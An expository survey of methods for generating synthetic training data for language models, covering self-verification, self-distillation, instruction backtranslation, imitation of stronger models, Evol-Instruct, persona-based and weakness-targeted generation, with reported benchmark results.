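Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a model can use checking to improve its own data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared the two abilities using 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They trained eight models on sentences stating the facts. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer to a question before they could produce it, and they retained recognition better when they were later trained on unrelated facts.

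A self-check can therefore recover facts that a model has half learned, but it can also accept outdated ones. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. The benefit of self-checking also varies a lot between models on school arithmetic. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports relative gains from one kind of check on seven sizes of Qwen-1.5, ranging from 7.46% for the 7-billion-parameter model to −6.09% for the 14-billion-parameter one, so larger models were not reliably better at judging themselves.

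Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, built a stricter filter for Qwen3-4B, which had already been instruction-tuned. The model wrote eight solutions to each question from an existing collection, without access to the answers. It then checked each solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the original, looked for errors of fact or logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. It ran each check five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time.

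After training, the model's score rose from 59.3 to 69.3 on AIME 2026 and from 39.3 to 46.0 on HMMT, two mathematics competitions. The average gain was 8.4 points (the paper's headline figure of 16.7 is the sum of the two gains). Replacing the three checks with a single question about correctness reduced the average gain to 4.9 points. Lee and Liang also applied the full filter to the original model's responses during the test, without any training. This took up to 168 model calls per problem and gave nearly the same scores, 68.0 and 45.3. The original model could thus already reach most of these answers with enough computation, and training reduced the computation needed, as the sharpening account predicts.

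Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered solutions to programming problems made the model worse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, found the opposite. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, then trained it on its own solutions without checking whether any worked. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models also improved.

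The benefit apparently did not come from correct solutions. In one test, Zhang and colleagues sampled so randomly that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, yet training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. They attribute the gains to how training changes the model's probabilities. Unlikely tokens cause errors at points in a program where only one token is right, but variety helps where several continuations could work. In their main experiments, they excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, and training on the outputs made those tokens rarer while keeping the useful variety. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's output never raised its score above 43.5%.

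The two papers used different sampling settings and different versions of Qwen3, which may explain why they disagree about unfiltered code. Nobody has run both methods under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier majority-voting methods, which rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, showed early promise but tended to collapse during long training runs.

### Information from outside

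Voting and self-checks reorganise what a model already contains. An external check adds to it. If $S$ is a signal from outside the model, the bound becomes

$$
I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)
$$

where the last term is what the signal reveals about the truth beyond what the model contains. Running a program against tests is such a signal, and so is comparing an answer with a key. The model writes several solutions, the check discards those that fail, and the model trains on the rest. Self-play training, in which a model also sets its own problems, can use the same kind of check. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, whereas a stronger teacher's response can supply a whole chain of reasoning.

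Few published methods are fully closed by this standard. Self-Instruct used seed tasks and a stopping rule. Lee and Liang used existing questions and chose among versions of the trained model by their scores on problems with known answers. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to ask where new information enters a method than as a judgment on self-generation.

### Instruction backtranslation

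Ordinary web pages can also supply the information. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual order by starting with human-written responses and having a model generate an instruction that each one might answer. The name comes from machine translation, where a model translates human-written text back into another language to create training pairs.

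The method starts with 3,200 human-written pairs and 502,000 passages from the web, and has two stages:

1. **Writing the instructions.** The researchers tune LLaMA on the human-written pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict an instruction from a response. It then writes an instruction for every web passage.
2. **Selecting the pairs.** Another copy of LLaMA, tuned on the same pairs in the normal direction, rates each new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers train a new model on the best pairs together with the human-written ones. That model rates all the pairs again, and its selection trains the final model, Humpback.

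The final selection kept 41,821 pairs with a score of at least 4.5. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback to text-davinci-003 83.71% of the time. The figure was 71.80% for Guanaco, a model of the same size tuned on 9,000 human-written examples, and 62.70% for LIMA, tuned on 1,000. Li, Yu and colleagues call Humpback the best model that did not learn from a stronger one, but in their own results LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, which they also class as non-distilled, scored 92.66%, compared with 87.94% for a Humpback of that size. LLaMA 2 Chat used 1.4 million human-annotated examples.

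Without selection, adding more web passages did not improve the model. Training on the selected passages alone worked no better than training on the human-written pairs alone, but combining them worked much better than either. The model that did the selecting was not especially accurate, so removing even some of the bad pairs seems to have been enough to help.

Part of the lead may come from the judge's preference for length, since the selected web responses averaged 1,663 characters and the human-written ones 1,072. The MMLU results also suggest that tuning changed the form of the model's answers more than its knowledge. Tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score from 54.8 to 59.0 with no worked examples in the prompt, but the untuned LLaMA scored 63.4 with five.

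The same paper offers evidence on how much a better teacher helps. The researchers tuned LLaMA-7B on increasing amounts of data from several datasets and fitted the win rate $w$ to $\alpha \log N + C$, where $N$ is the number of examples. A higher $\alpha$ means that the win rate rises faster as examples are added. $\alpha$ was 1.99 for Alpaca's data and 5.40 for a version in which GPT-4 answered Alpaca's instructions. Humpback's data reached 6.95 without a stronger teacher, although it drew on both kinds of human-written responses.

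### Whether imitation copies ability or style

By May 2023, several groups had followed Alpaca and reported models that nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested whether such models had gained ChatGPT's abilities. They collected ChatGPT's responses from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's responses as good as ChatGPT's or better.

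Benchmarks gave a very different picture. Training on more of ChatGPT's conversations brought little or no improvement in knowledge, programming or problem solving, and sometimes did harm. Using a larger base model helped consistently. The researchers also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions. The scores on that benchmark were:

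| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT questions in the benchmark's style | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The students did, however, copy its style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT, when sampled a second time, 83%. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and that crowd workers without specialist knowledge had missed the errors.

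The evidence on the raters is strong, because people rated the same models highly that did badly on tests with fixed answers. The Natural Questions scores are harder to interpret. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer, so a model trained to reply in full paragraphs can be marked wrong even when its reply contains the correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks in this way. Format could also explain much of the gain from the narrow data, since the 6,000 questions teach the expected format but cover few of the facts in the test.

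The criticism also covered only simple ways of collecting data, and the researchers acknowledged that a far larger and more varied dataset might close the gap. Li, Yu and colleagues later found that responses kept improving as they added selected data, though they measured this mainly with a model judge, whose ratings can be influenced by a response's style.

Better evidence came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways of training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It tested the results on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where the answers are numbers, so an authoritative tone could not have raised the score. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and received rewards for correct answers, brought it to 47.0%. Training on responses from DeepSeek-R1,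 a much larger model, brought it to 72.6%.

Imitation can therefore transfer ability when the responses show how to solve a problem and the student is strong enough to follow them. This fits the original criticism's point that the base model matters most, but it does not support the broader claim that imitation is a "false promise". The comparison also provides little evidence about facts, which a student cannot work out from a demonstration if it never learned them.

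### How much a base model already holds

The debate about imitation led to the more general question of how much of a tuned model's ability was there before tuning. *LIMA* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the criticism, introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly teaches a style of response. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. *LIMA* tested this with 1,000 examples, chosen so that the requests varied and the responses shared one style.

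Success with few examples shows that a little tuning goes a long way, but not how much ability it leaves out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* made this objection to the early studies. In February 2026 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposed a way to measure the amount. It defines the complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as

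$$
C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}
$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The length of the shortest program that reaches the target score measures how much information the model still lacked. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a few additional parameters. The model compresses any text in the program, so text to which it already assigns high probability adds few bits.

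A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo3-32B, a base model with openly published training data, to 72.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Without one, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43. The best scores on IFEval required programs of a little over a megabyte.

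Reaching the highest scores could take far longer programs. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stopped improving on GSM8K only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. This partly reconciles the hypothesis with its critics' observation that performance keeps rising with more tuning, since a few hundred bytes can bring out most of an ability while the last part takes much more. After full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to either OLMo3-7B or SmolLM3. Their post-training had included the training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may partly explain that result.

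These lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs might exist. Even so, they are enough to show that the base models already had most of what they needed to score well. An improvement after training on synthetic data therefore does not necessarily mean that the ability came from the teacher.

### How synthetic responses became standard

Developers adopted synthetic data before these questions were settled. In an early example, models generated over 98% of the alignment training data for Nemotron-4 340B, according to NVIDIA's June 2024 report. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for training a model to rate responses. The first teacher, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, was much smaller than the student. NVIDIA then used the tuned student to write the data for the next round, so the process began as distillation from a weaker model and continued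 partly as self-generation, with human ratings as an outside signal.

Open recipes soon combined many sources. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024, used about 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, some of them written with the help of personas. DeepSeek's training set for its smaller reasoning models had about 800,000 responses. Roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems that DeepSeek sampled from its own model and filtered for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, released in July 2025, used 22 datasets totaling 1.8 billion tokens. Where existing data lacked written-out reasoning, Hugging Face had Qwen3-32B answer the prompts again.

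Synthetic chat now dominates this stage of training, but few of these recipes use only self-generation or only distillation. A single dataset may combine instructions from users, responses from a larger model and filtering by an automatic check. Developers then can't tell from a model's overall score which of these helped.

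## What separates targeted from general generation

Instruction generation is targeted when the prompt states a property or skill to aim for, whichever model writes the data. In general generation, the prompt states no such aim. Three common aims are greater complexity, more diversity, and practice on what a particular model does badly. Each can be defined by the different information it adds to the generator's prompt.

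### What goes into the prompt

Let $G$ be the generator and $x$ the instruction it writes. The four kinds of generation are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{General:}\quad & x \sim p_G(x \mid s_1,\dots,s_k)\\
\text{Complexity:}\quad & x \sim p_G(x \mid u,\,o)\\
\text{Persona:}\quad & x \sim p_G(x \mid c,\,t)\\
\text{Weakness:}\quad & x \sim p_G(x \mid w_M)
\end{aligned}
$$

In each line, the probability that $G$ writes $x$ depends on the terms to the right of the bar. In general generation, these are a random sample of tasks, $s_1$ to $s_k$, with $k = 8$ in Self-Instruct. For complexity, they are an existing instruction $u$ and a rewriting operation $o$, such as adding a requirement. For personas, they are a short description of a person, $c$, and a type of task, $t$, such as a mathematics problem. For weaknesses, the term $w_M$ describes what the student, $M$, got wrong in testing.

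Only weakness-based generation depends on the student. If a developer replaces only the student, $w_M$ changes but the other three prompts stay the same. Self-Instruct doesn't depend on the student, even though GPT-3 was both generator and student. Its prompts included nothing about GPT-3's performance, and the same instructions could have trained any other model.

In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) prompt one generator in two ways to write practice tasks for a small computer-use agent, a model that operates software by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Both prompts contain earlier tasks, screenshots and details of the software. The targeted prompt also contains a report on the agent's failures, which the general prompt omits so that the generator explores functions not yet covered.

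*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) defines a targeted generator more narrowly, as a function of a dataset and the student model trained on it. Rewriting for complexity would not qualify. The definition also requires the new data to train a better model than the old data did, so a generator that doesn't achieve this isn't counted as targeted. If targeting were defined only by the generator's inputs, experiments could test whether it helps.

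### One problem, three targets

Suppose the existing data include a problem that asks whether a truck with a 15-gallon tank that travels 20 miles per gallon must refuel on a 200-mile trip. The trip takes 200 / 20 = 10 gallons, so the answer is no. The problem is adapted from one in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a large collection of personas called Persona Hub. A general method might show the generator this problem along with seven unrelated tasks and get back a request to write an email. The targeted methods could produce the following.

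| Goal | In the prompt | New problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The truck problem and an instruction to add a reasoning step | The truck travels only 12 miles per gallon for the last 80 miles. Must it refuel? | No. It needs 120 / 20 + 80 / 12 ≈ 12.7 gallons. |
| Diversity | A request for a mathematics problem and a chemist persona | A compound decays at a first-order rate of 0.5 per minute. How long does its concentration take to fall from 1.0 to 0.25? | ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 minutes |
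| Weakness | A report that the student fails at unit conversion | The tank holds 57 litres, the trip is 322 kilometres and the truck travels 20 miles per gallon. Must it refuel? | No. It needs about 38 litres. |

The more complex version takes an extra step, but its answer is still no. A model that ignored the change in mileage would get the right answer for the wrong reason, so checking only the final answer could miss the error.

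The chemistry problem also comes from Persona Hub. The persona changed the mathematics as well as the setting, because the student now needs logarithms. A nurse persona might have changed only the setting, so that the van carried medical supplies but the problem needed the same division as before.

In the weakness example, the mileage has to stay in miles per gallon, because if every quantity were metric, the student could just divide and would get no practice in converting units. One wrong answer is not enough to diagnose the weakness. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRAFT* that a low mathematics score may come from a wrong equation, an arithmetic error, a skipped step or missing units. A student that solves the original problem but repeatedly fails versions with mixed units probably has trouble with conversion.

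### Complexity and difficulty

The text of the rewritten truck problem is enough to show that it is more complex, but not that it is more difficult. Complexity depends only on the instruction, whereas difficulty also depends on who is answering:

$$
d(x,M) = 1 - \Pr(M \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly})
$$

If one model solves a problem in nine of ten attempts and another solves it in three, the problem's difficulty is about 0.1 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, but its complexity is the same for both.

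The length of a model's response can be only weakly related to the time an algorithm needs to solve the same problem. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on twelve standard computing problems, each with lists of 10 to 100 items. They ranked the problems by an algorithm's worst-case running time and by the average length of a model's response. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.008 and 0.213.

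With lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers add up to a given total, even though computer scientists class subset sum as far harder. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting is hard for a language model because it requires a long answer in which errors can spread, while a local search often solves subset sum. This is only indirect evidence about rewritten prompts, because worst-case running time is a different measure from the number of requirements in an instruction.

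*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) similarly found that on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the linguistic difficulty of the text was largely independent of how hard the task was to learn.

Papers often use "complexity" and "difficulty" interchangeably. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) informally explains complexity as "difficulty" or "compositionality". *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that difficulty has no generally accepted rigorous definition, then treats complexity as part of it. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) uses "complexity" for a ratio comparing how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction. That ratio changes with the model, so it is closer to difficulty, although it does not count failures.

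Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 ways of ordering training examples, usually from easy to hard. Some measured difficulty by the length or structure of the text, others by a model's errors during training. Two studies can therefore both report that starting with easy examples helps while using different definitions of "easy", which makes their results hard to compare.

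Evol-Instruct, the best-known method for increasing complexity, has the same ambiguity. *WizardLM* (2023), which introduced it, prompts a model to rewrite an instruction into a version that is "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The student was LLaMA-7B, but the rewriting did not use its failures. The method controls complexity, on the assumption that more complex instructions will also be more difficult.

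Models tend to find the same problems difficult. Wu and colleagues ranked combinations of problem and list size by each model's best accuracy, and the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.75. One model's failures may therefore help predict another's, so a developer might get some of the benefit of targeting weaknesses without testing the student model.

### The premise behind each goal

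The argument for making instructions more complex is that existing ones are too easy. *WizardLM* describes human-written instructions as mostly easy or moderate, and suggests that few annotators are experts and that people tire of writing hard requests. The premise would be wrong if, in a matched comparison, student models learned as much from the original instructions as from the rewritten ones, even when tested on demanding tasks. A simpler check is to test the student on the original instructions before training, since they are not too easy for it if it fails many of them.

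The case for personas is that existing instructions are too alike. Ge and colleagues start from the fact that a model without random sampling produces one output per prompt, and they say that sampling alone usually adds little diversity. Varied data on a large scale therefore need many different prompts. They describe two earlier ways to get them:

- **Instance-driven generation** builds new examples from existing ones, as Self-Instruct does. Ge and colleagues object that the results rarely go far beyond the seed examples.
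- **Key-point-driven generation** works through a list of topics or concepts. They consider a complete list impractical outside a narrow field such as mathematics.

Persona-driven and instance-driven methods differ less than they seem to. Ge and colleagues argue that personas are easy to collect in large numbers and fit almost any type of task. They derive most personas from web pages by asking a model who would read or write each one, so existing text still supplies the variety. *FineInstructions* showed that an instance-driven method can also produce a very large dataset if its source is large.

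The premise would be false if the same number of instructions written without personas covered as many kinds of problem and trained an equally good model. If personas changed only names and settings, that would not refute the premise, but it would show that personas are a poor remedy.

Weakness targeting assumes that general data mostly cover things the student already does well. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) argues that a model writing without constraints produces too many examples of skills it has mastered. This excess would not matter if general data worked as well as targeted data in a matched comparison. If data based on another model's failures helped as much as data based on the student's own, the benefit would come from hard tasks in general.

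Kim and colleagues ran both tests. Their full method raised an agent called EvoCUA-8B from an average success rate of 40.7% to 55.2% on four desktop programs. Without the failure report, the same repeated generation reached only 45.7%. They also trained each of two agents on tasks built from the other's failures, with these success rates in percent:

| Agent | Source of failures | Calc | Impress | VLC | VSCode |
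|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | Untrained | 11.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 51.3 |
| | EvoCUA-8B | 9.9 | 27.5 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| | Its own | 19.2 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 62.3 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Untrained | 28.1 | 37.7 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| | OpenCUA-7B | 39.0 | 43.3 | 47.1 | 73.9 |
| | Its own | 41.1 | 50.4 | 56.9 | 72.5 |

Agents did better with their own failures than with each other's in seven of the eight comparisons, which supports the premise. But EvoCUA-8B also gained from OpenCUA-7B's failures on every program, and on VSCode it gained slightly more from them than from its own. OpenCUA-7B did badly with EvoCUA-8B's failures, perhaps because tasks that the stronger agent fails are too hard for the weaker one to learn from.

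The method also keeps only tasks that the diagnosed agent failed and a stronger teacher completed, so the differences reflect this filtering as well as what the generator wrote. The agents learned from pairs of better and worse actions, so the results may not apply to instruction tuning.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Evol-Instruct aims for diversity as well as complexity. One of its six operations, evolving "in breadth", prompts the generator for a new instruction in the same subject that is rarer but about equally long and difficult. This prompt has the same form as a complexity prompt, an existing instruction and an operation, so one has to read the operation to tell which goal it serves. *WizardLM* chose among the six operations with equal probability, so about a sixth of its attempted rewrites were for diversity, and the trained model's score reflects both goals.

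Personas can also be used to generate data for a chosen skill. Tülu 3 used them to generate mathematics problems, programming problems and instructions with checkable requirements. The task type $t$ in each prompt selects the skill, and the persona $c$ varies the examples. An improvement in the skill might come entirely from $t$, so testing whether personas help requires a comparison with data generated from the same task types without personas.

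The method called Self-Align comes closer to weakness targeting. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* extended Self-Instruct with a procedure called topic-guided red-teaming, after the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. It has three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 20 types of instruction that a "static" model, one whose knowledge stops at training, could not answer or might get wrong. Examples are questions that need real-time information, knowledge of future events or legal expertise.
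2. The base model, LLaMA-65B, proposed topics for each type, such as water, and the researchers removed duplicates.
3. The same model wrote new instructions for each combination of type and topic.

Topic-guided generation, which used 20 instruction types, produced 99,121 prompts, and ordinary Self-Instruct produced 267,597. Before answering each prompt, the model chose which of 16 written principles applied. The ordinary prompts often called for reasoning and creativity, while the topic-guided ones more often called for reciting knowledge and giving balanced views.

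This is still not weakness targeting, because the researchers chose the types without measuring LLaMA's failures and would have chosen the same list for any static model. Measurement would add little for some types, since no static model can know today's weather without looking it up. But models vary in how much law they know, so only a test can show whether a given model needs practice on legal questions.

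Likewise, writing examples for every skill on a list that a developer draws up in advance is targeted generation, but it becomes weakness targeting only when the student model's results determine which skills get examples. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) combines the two. Every student works through a fixed curriculum, and the method generates remedial examples only for modules that the student fails. Students passed 86% to 92% of modules the first time, so only a small share of modules called for remedial examples.

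A method can also depend on the student without testing its answers. Jayaraman and colleagues map training examples using the student's embeddings and generate new ones where the map is sparse. They found that the student tended to be less accurate in sparse regions, so sparsity serves as a proxy for failure. By the definition above, this method targets weaknesses only to the extent that sparsity predicts failure, since a student may do well on a rare kind of problem and badly on a common one.

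## Rewriting instructions to make them more complex

Evol-Instruct has a language model rewrite instructions over several rounds, making them slightly more complex each time. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University introduced it in April 2023 in *WizardLM*, which is also the name of the model they trained. ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered them, and LLaMA was trained on the results, so the method was a form of distillation.

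### The six operations

For each instruction, a program picks one of the six rewriting prompts at random. Five make the instruction more complex, which *WizardLM* calls evolving "in depth", and the sixth, the in-breadth prompt, is for creating a new instruction. Here is what each could do to the request "Plan a dinner for four people."

| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
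| Add constraints | One more requirement | Plan a dinner for four people that needs only one pan. |
| Deepen | A broader or deeper question | Plan a dinner for four people and explain what each dish adds to a balanced diet. |
| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | Plan a Thai green curry for two adults and two teenagers. |
| Add reasoning steps | An explicit request for several steps of reasoning | Plan a dinner for four people, working out step by step when to start each dish. |
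| Complicate the input | Data in a format such as XML, Python code or a database table | Plan a dinner for four people from the ingredients in this table. (The table follows.) |
| Evolve in breadth | A rarer request in the same field, about as long and difficult | Plan the meals for a two-day canoe trip. |

All six prompts require a result that is reasonable and that people can understand and answer. Four of the in-depth prompts also require ChatGPT to keep any table, code or other input and to add only 10 to 20 words. The researchers set this word limit to keep each step small, because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the student model generalise worse. The prompt for complicating the input has no such limit, since a table or program takes up more room. That prompt is also the only one with worked examples.

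### One instruction over three rounds

Complexity builds up because each round starts from the previous round's output. Suppose the program happens to pick three in-depth operations in a row for the dinner request:

| Round | Operation | Instruction | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Plan a dinner for four people. | 6 |
| 1 | Add constraints | Plan a dinner for four people, spending no more than $30 on ingredients from an ordinary supermarket. | 17 |
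| 2 | Make concrete | Plan a vegetarian lasagne, a green salad and a fruit dessert for two adults and two children, spending no more than $30 on ingredients from an ordinary supermarket. | 28 |
| 3 | Add reasoning steps | The same request, followed by: Work out step by step when to start each dish so that all three are ready at 7 p.m. | 47 |

Almost any menu would satisfy the original request, but a response to the last version has to cover three particular dishes, stay within a budget and include a workable schedule.

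Many instructions do not keep their original task through four rounds, because each round has a one-in-six chance of using the in-breadth operation, which replaces the task. The chance of avoiding this operation is (5/6)³, or 58%, over three rounds and 48% over four. If every rewrite succeeded, about half of the fourth-round instructions would descend from a replacement task.

### Filtering and merging the rounds

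After ChatGPT has answered a rewritten instruction, the program discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

1. **No new information.** ChatGPT judges that the old and new instructions have the same requirements and the same depth and breadth.
2. **A probable refusal.** The response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
3. **An empty response.** It contains only punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
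4. **Copied wording.** The new instruction contains phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

When a rewrite fails, the earlier version goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. After the last round, the researchers merge the original instructions with the successful rewrites from every round and shuffle them, so the student trains on easy and complex instructions together.

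WizardLM started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds of rewriting, ending with about 250,000 instructions. The four rounds attempted 208,000 rewrites, which would have made 260,000 instructions with the originals, so the filters seem to have removed only about 5% of the rewrites.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 70,000 instructions to match the size of the training set for Vicuna, a rival model. Vicuna is LLaMA tuned on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. About a fifth of WizardLM's sample would have been unchanged Alpaca instructions.

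### WizardLM's results in 2023

The first version of *WizardLM* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 218 requests. In human comparisons, its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. Against ChatGPT it won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 40.8%, with the rest tied. On requests rated 8 or more out of 10 for difficulty, it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

The result on hard requests is weak evidence that WizardLM outperformed its teacher. The researchers built the test set and rated its difficulty themselves, and the hard requests made up only part of a small set. GPT-4's judgments on these requests also differed from the human raters'.

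The conference version of *WizardLM*, published in 2024, no longer makes the claim about hard requests. It reports on a 13-billion-parameter model instead. Ten annotators ranked responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one, and they preferred WizardLM to Alpaca and Vicuna. Other tests gave these scores:

| Test | Alpaca | Vicuna | WizardLM | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
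| The researchers' 218 requests (GPT-4 as judge, ChatGPT = 100) | 76.6 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 100 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.25 | 70.43 | 75.31 | 89.37 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 8.35 | 24.34 | 37.15 | 80.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 41.62 | 52.68 | 50.55 | 47.0 |

WizardLM's lead over Vicuna in arithmetic may come partly from the subjects in its data. ChatGPT classified 11.8% of a sample of Alpaca's instructions as mathematics, compared with 4.3% of ShareGPT's. When the researchers rewrote ShareGPT's instructions instead of Alpaca's, the GSM8K score fell to 31.46, while the AlpacaEval score rose to 86.32. Training on all 250,000 instructions instead of 70,000 raised the AlpacaEval score only to 78.10. Changing the starting instructions therefore improved the AlpacaEval score more than using over three times as much data.

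The comparison with Alpaca is more closely matched. The researchers retrained Alpaca on 70,000 instructions with responses from ChatGPT, so the teacher and the number of examples were the same for both models. Response lengths could still differ, since more complex requests usually call for longer answers.

To check whether rewriting made instructions more complex, the researchers had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and five people rate a sample of 600 instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average human rating was 3.15 for Alpaca's original instructions and 5.51, 5.86, 6.49 and 6.82 after one, two, three and four rounds of rewriting. The first round accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The researchers prompted ChatGPT for a single rating of "difficulty and complexity", so its ratings cannot separate the two.

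### WizardCoder

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted the method to programming with five new operations. The rewriting model, gpt-3.5-turbo, could:

- add a requirement, in about ten words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one;
- add reasoning steps;
- include a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference;
- demand a program that uses less time or memory, though only occasionally.

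WizardCoder started with about 20,000 basic programming instructions from the Code Alpaca dataset. After each round of rewriting, the researchers trained a model on all the data so far and tested it on a separate set of problems, planning to stop when the score fell. The score peaked after three rounds, when the dataset had about 78,000 examples.

Training on these examples raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter base model for code, from 33.6% to 57.3%. Its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose from 43.6% to 51.8%. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python improved from 53.7% to 71.5% on HumanEval and from 56.2% to 61.2% on MBPP.

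Each round had added data, so Luo and colleagues also trained separate models on roughly equal numbers of examples from each round. The model trained on the original instructions scored 45.7% on HumanEval, and those trained on rewriting rounds one to four scored 56.1%, 53.0%, 54.3% and 51.2%. Rewriting helped even without extra examples, but repeated rewriting did not help further unless the rounds were combined. If greater complexity alone caused the improvement, the later rounds should have done best. Part of the first round's gain may also come from the teacher model, because gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the responses to the rewritten instructions, while the original instructions kept the responses already in Code Alpaca.

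The quality of the rewriting model mattered less than one might expect. When GPT-4 replaced gpt-3.5-turbo as the rewriter, StarCoder's score went from 59.8% to 62.2% under a slightly different test procedure. With an open CodeLlama model as the rewriter, the score was 55.5%.

### MathSmith

A rewritten problem usually stays close to the problem it came from. Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *MathSmith*, avoid starting problems altogether and train a model to build hard mathematics problems from concepts. Their method has three stages:

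1. **Collecting concepts.** GPT-4o summarises pages from PlanetMath, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, into about 11,000 concepts with explanations.
2. **Learning the format.** GPT-4o receives five random concepts at a time and writes a problem in five planned steps. Each problem must use at least two of nine strategies for making it harder, such as combining topics, adding distracting information or considering extreme cases. About 8,000 of these examples train Qwen3-8B to write problems in the same way.
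3. **Learning to write harder problems.** Reinforcement learning rewards Qwen3-8B for problems that make another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reason at length.

In the third stage, the larger model solves each problem $K=5$ times. The reward is

$$
r = r_{\text{structure}} + 0.7\,\frac{1}{K\,T_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i + 0.3\,c
$$

Here $r_{\text{structure}}$ rewards the correct format, $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens in the $i$-th chain of reasoning, and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The last term, $c$, is 1 if more than half of the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

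Length is an imperfect sign of complexity because a model can also write a lot when a problem is confusing. If the solver reaches the maximum length every time but never settles on an answer, the problem still receives 0.7 on top of the format reward. A clear problem on which the solver's answers agree receives more than that only if the reasoning averages over 57% of the maximum length.

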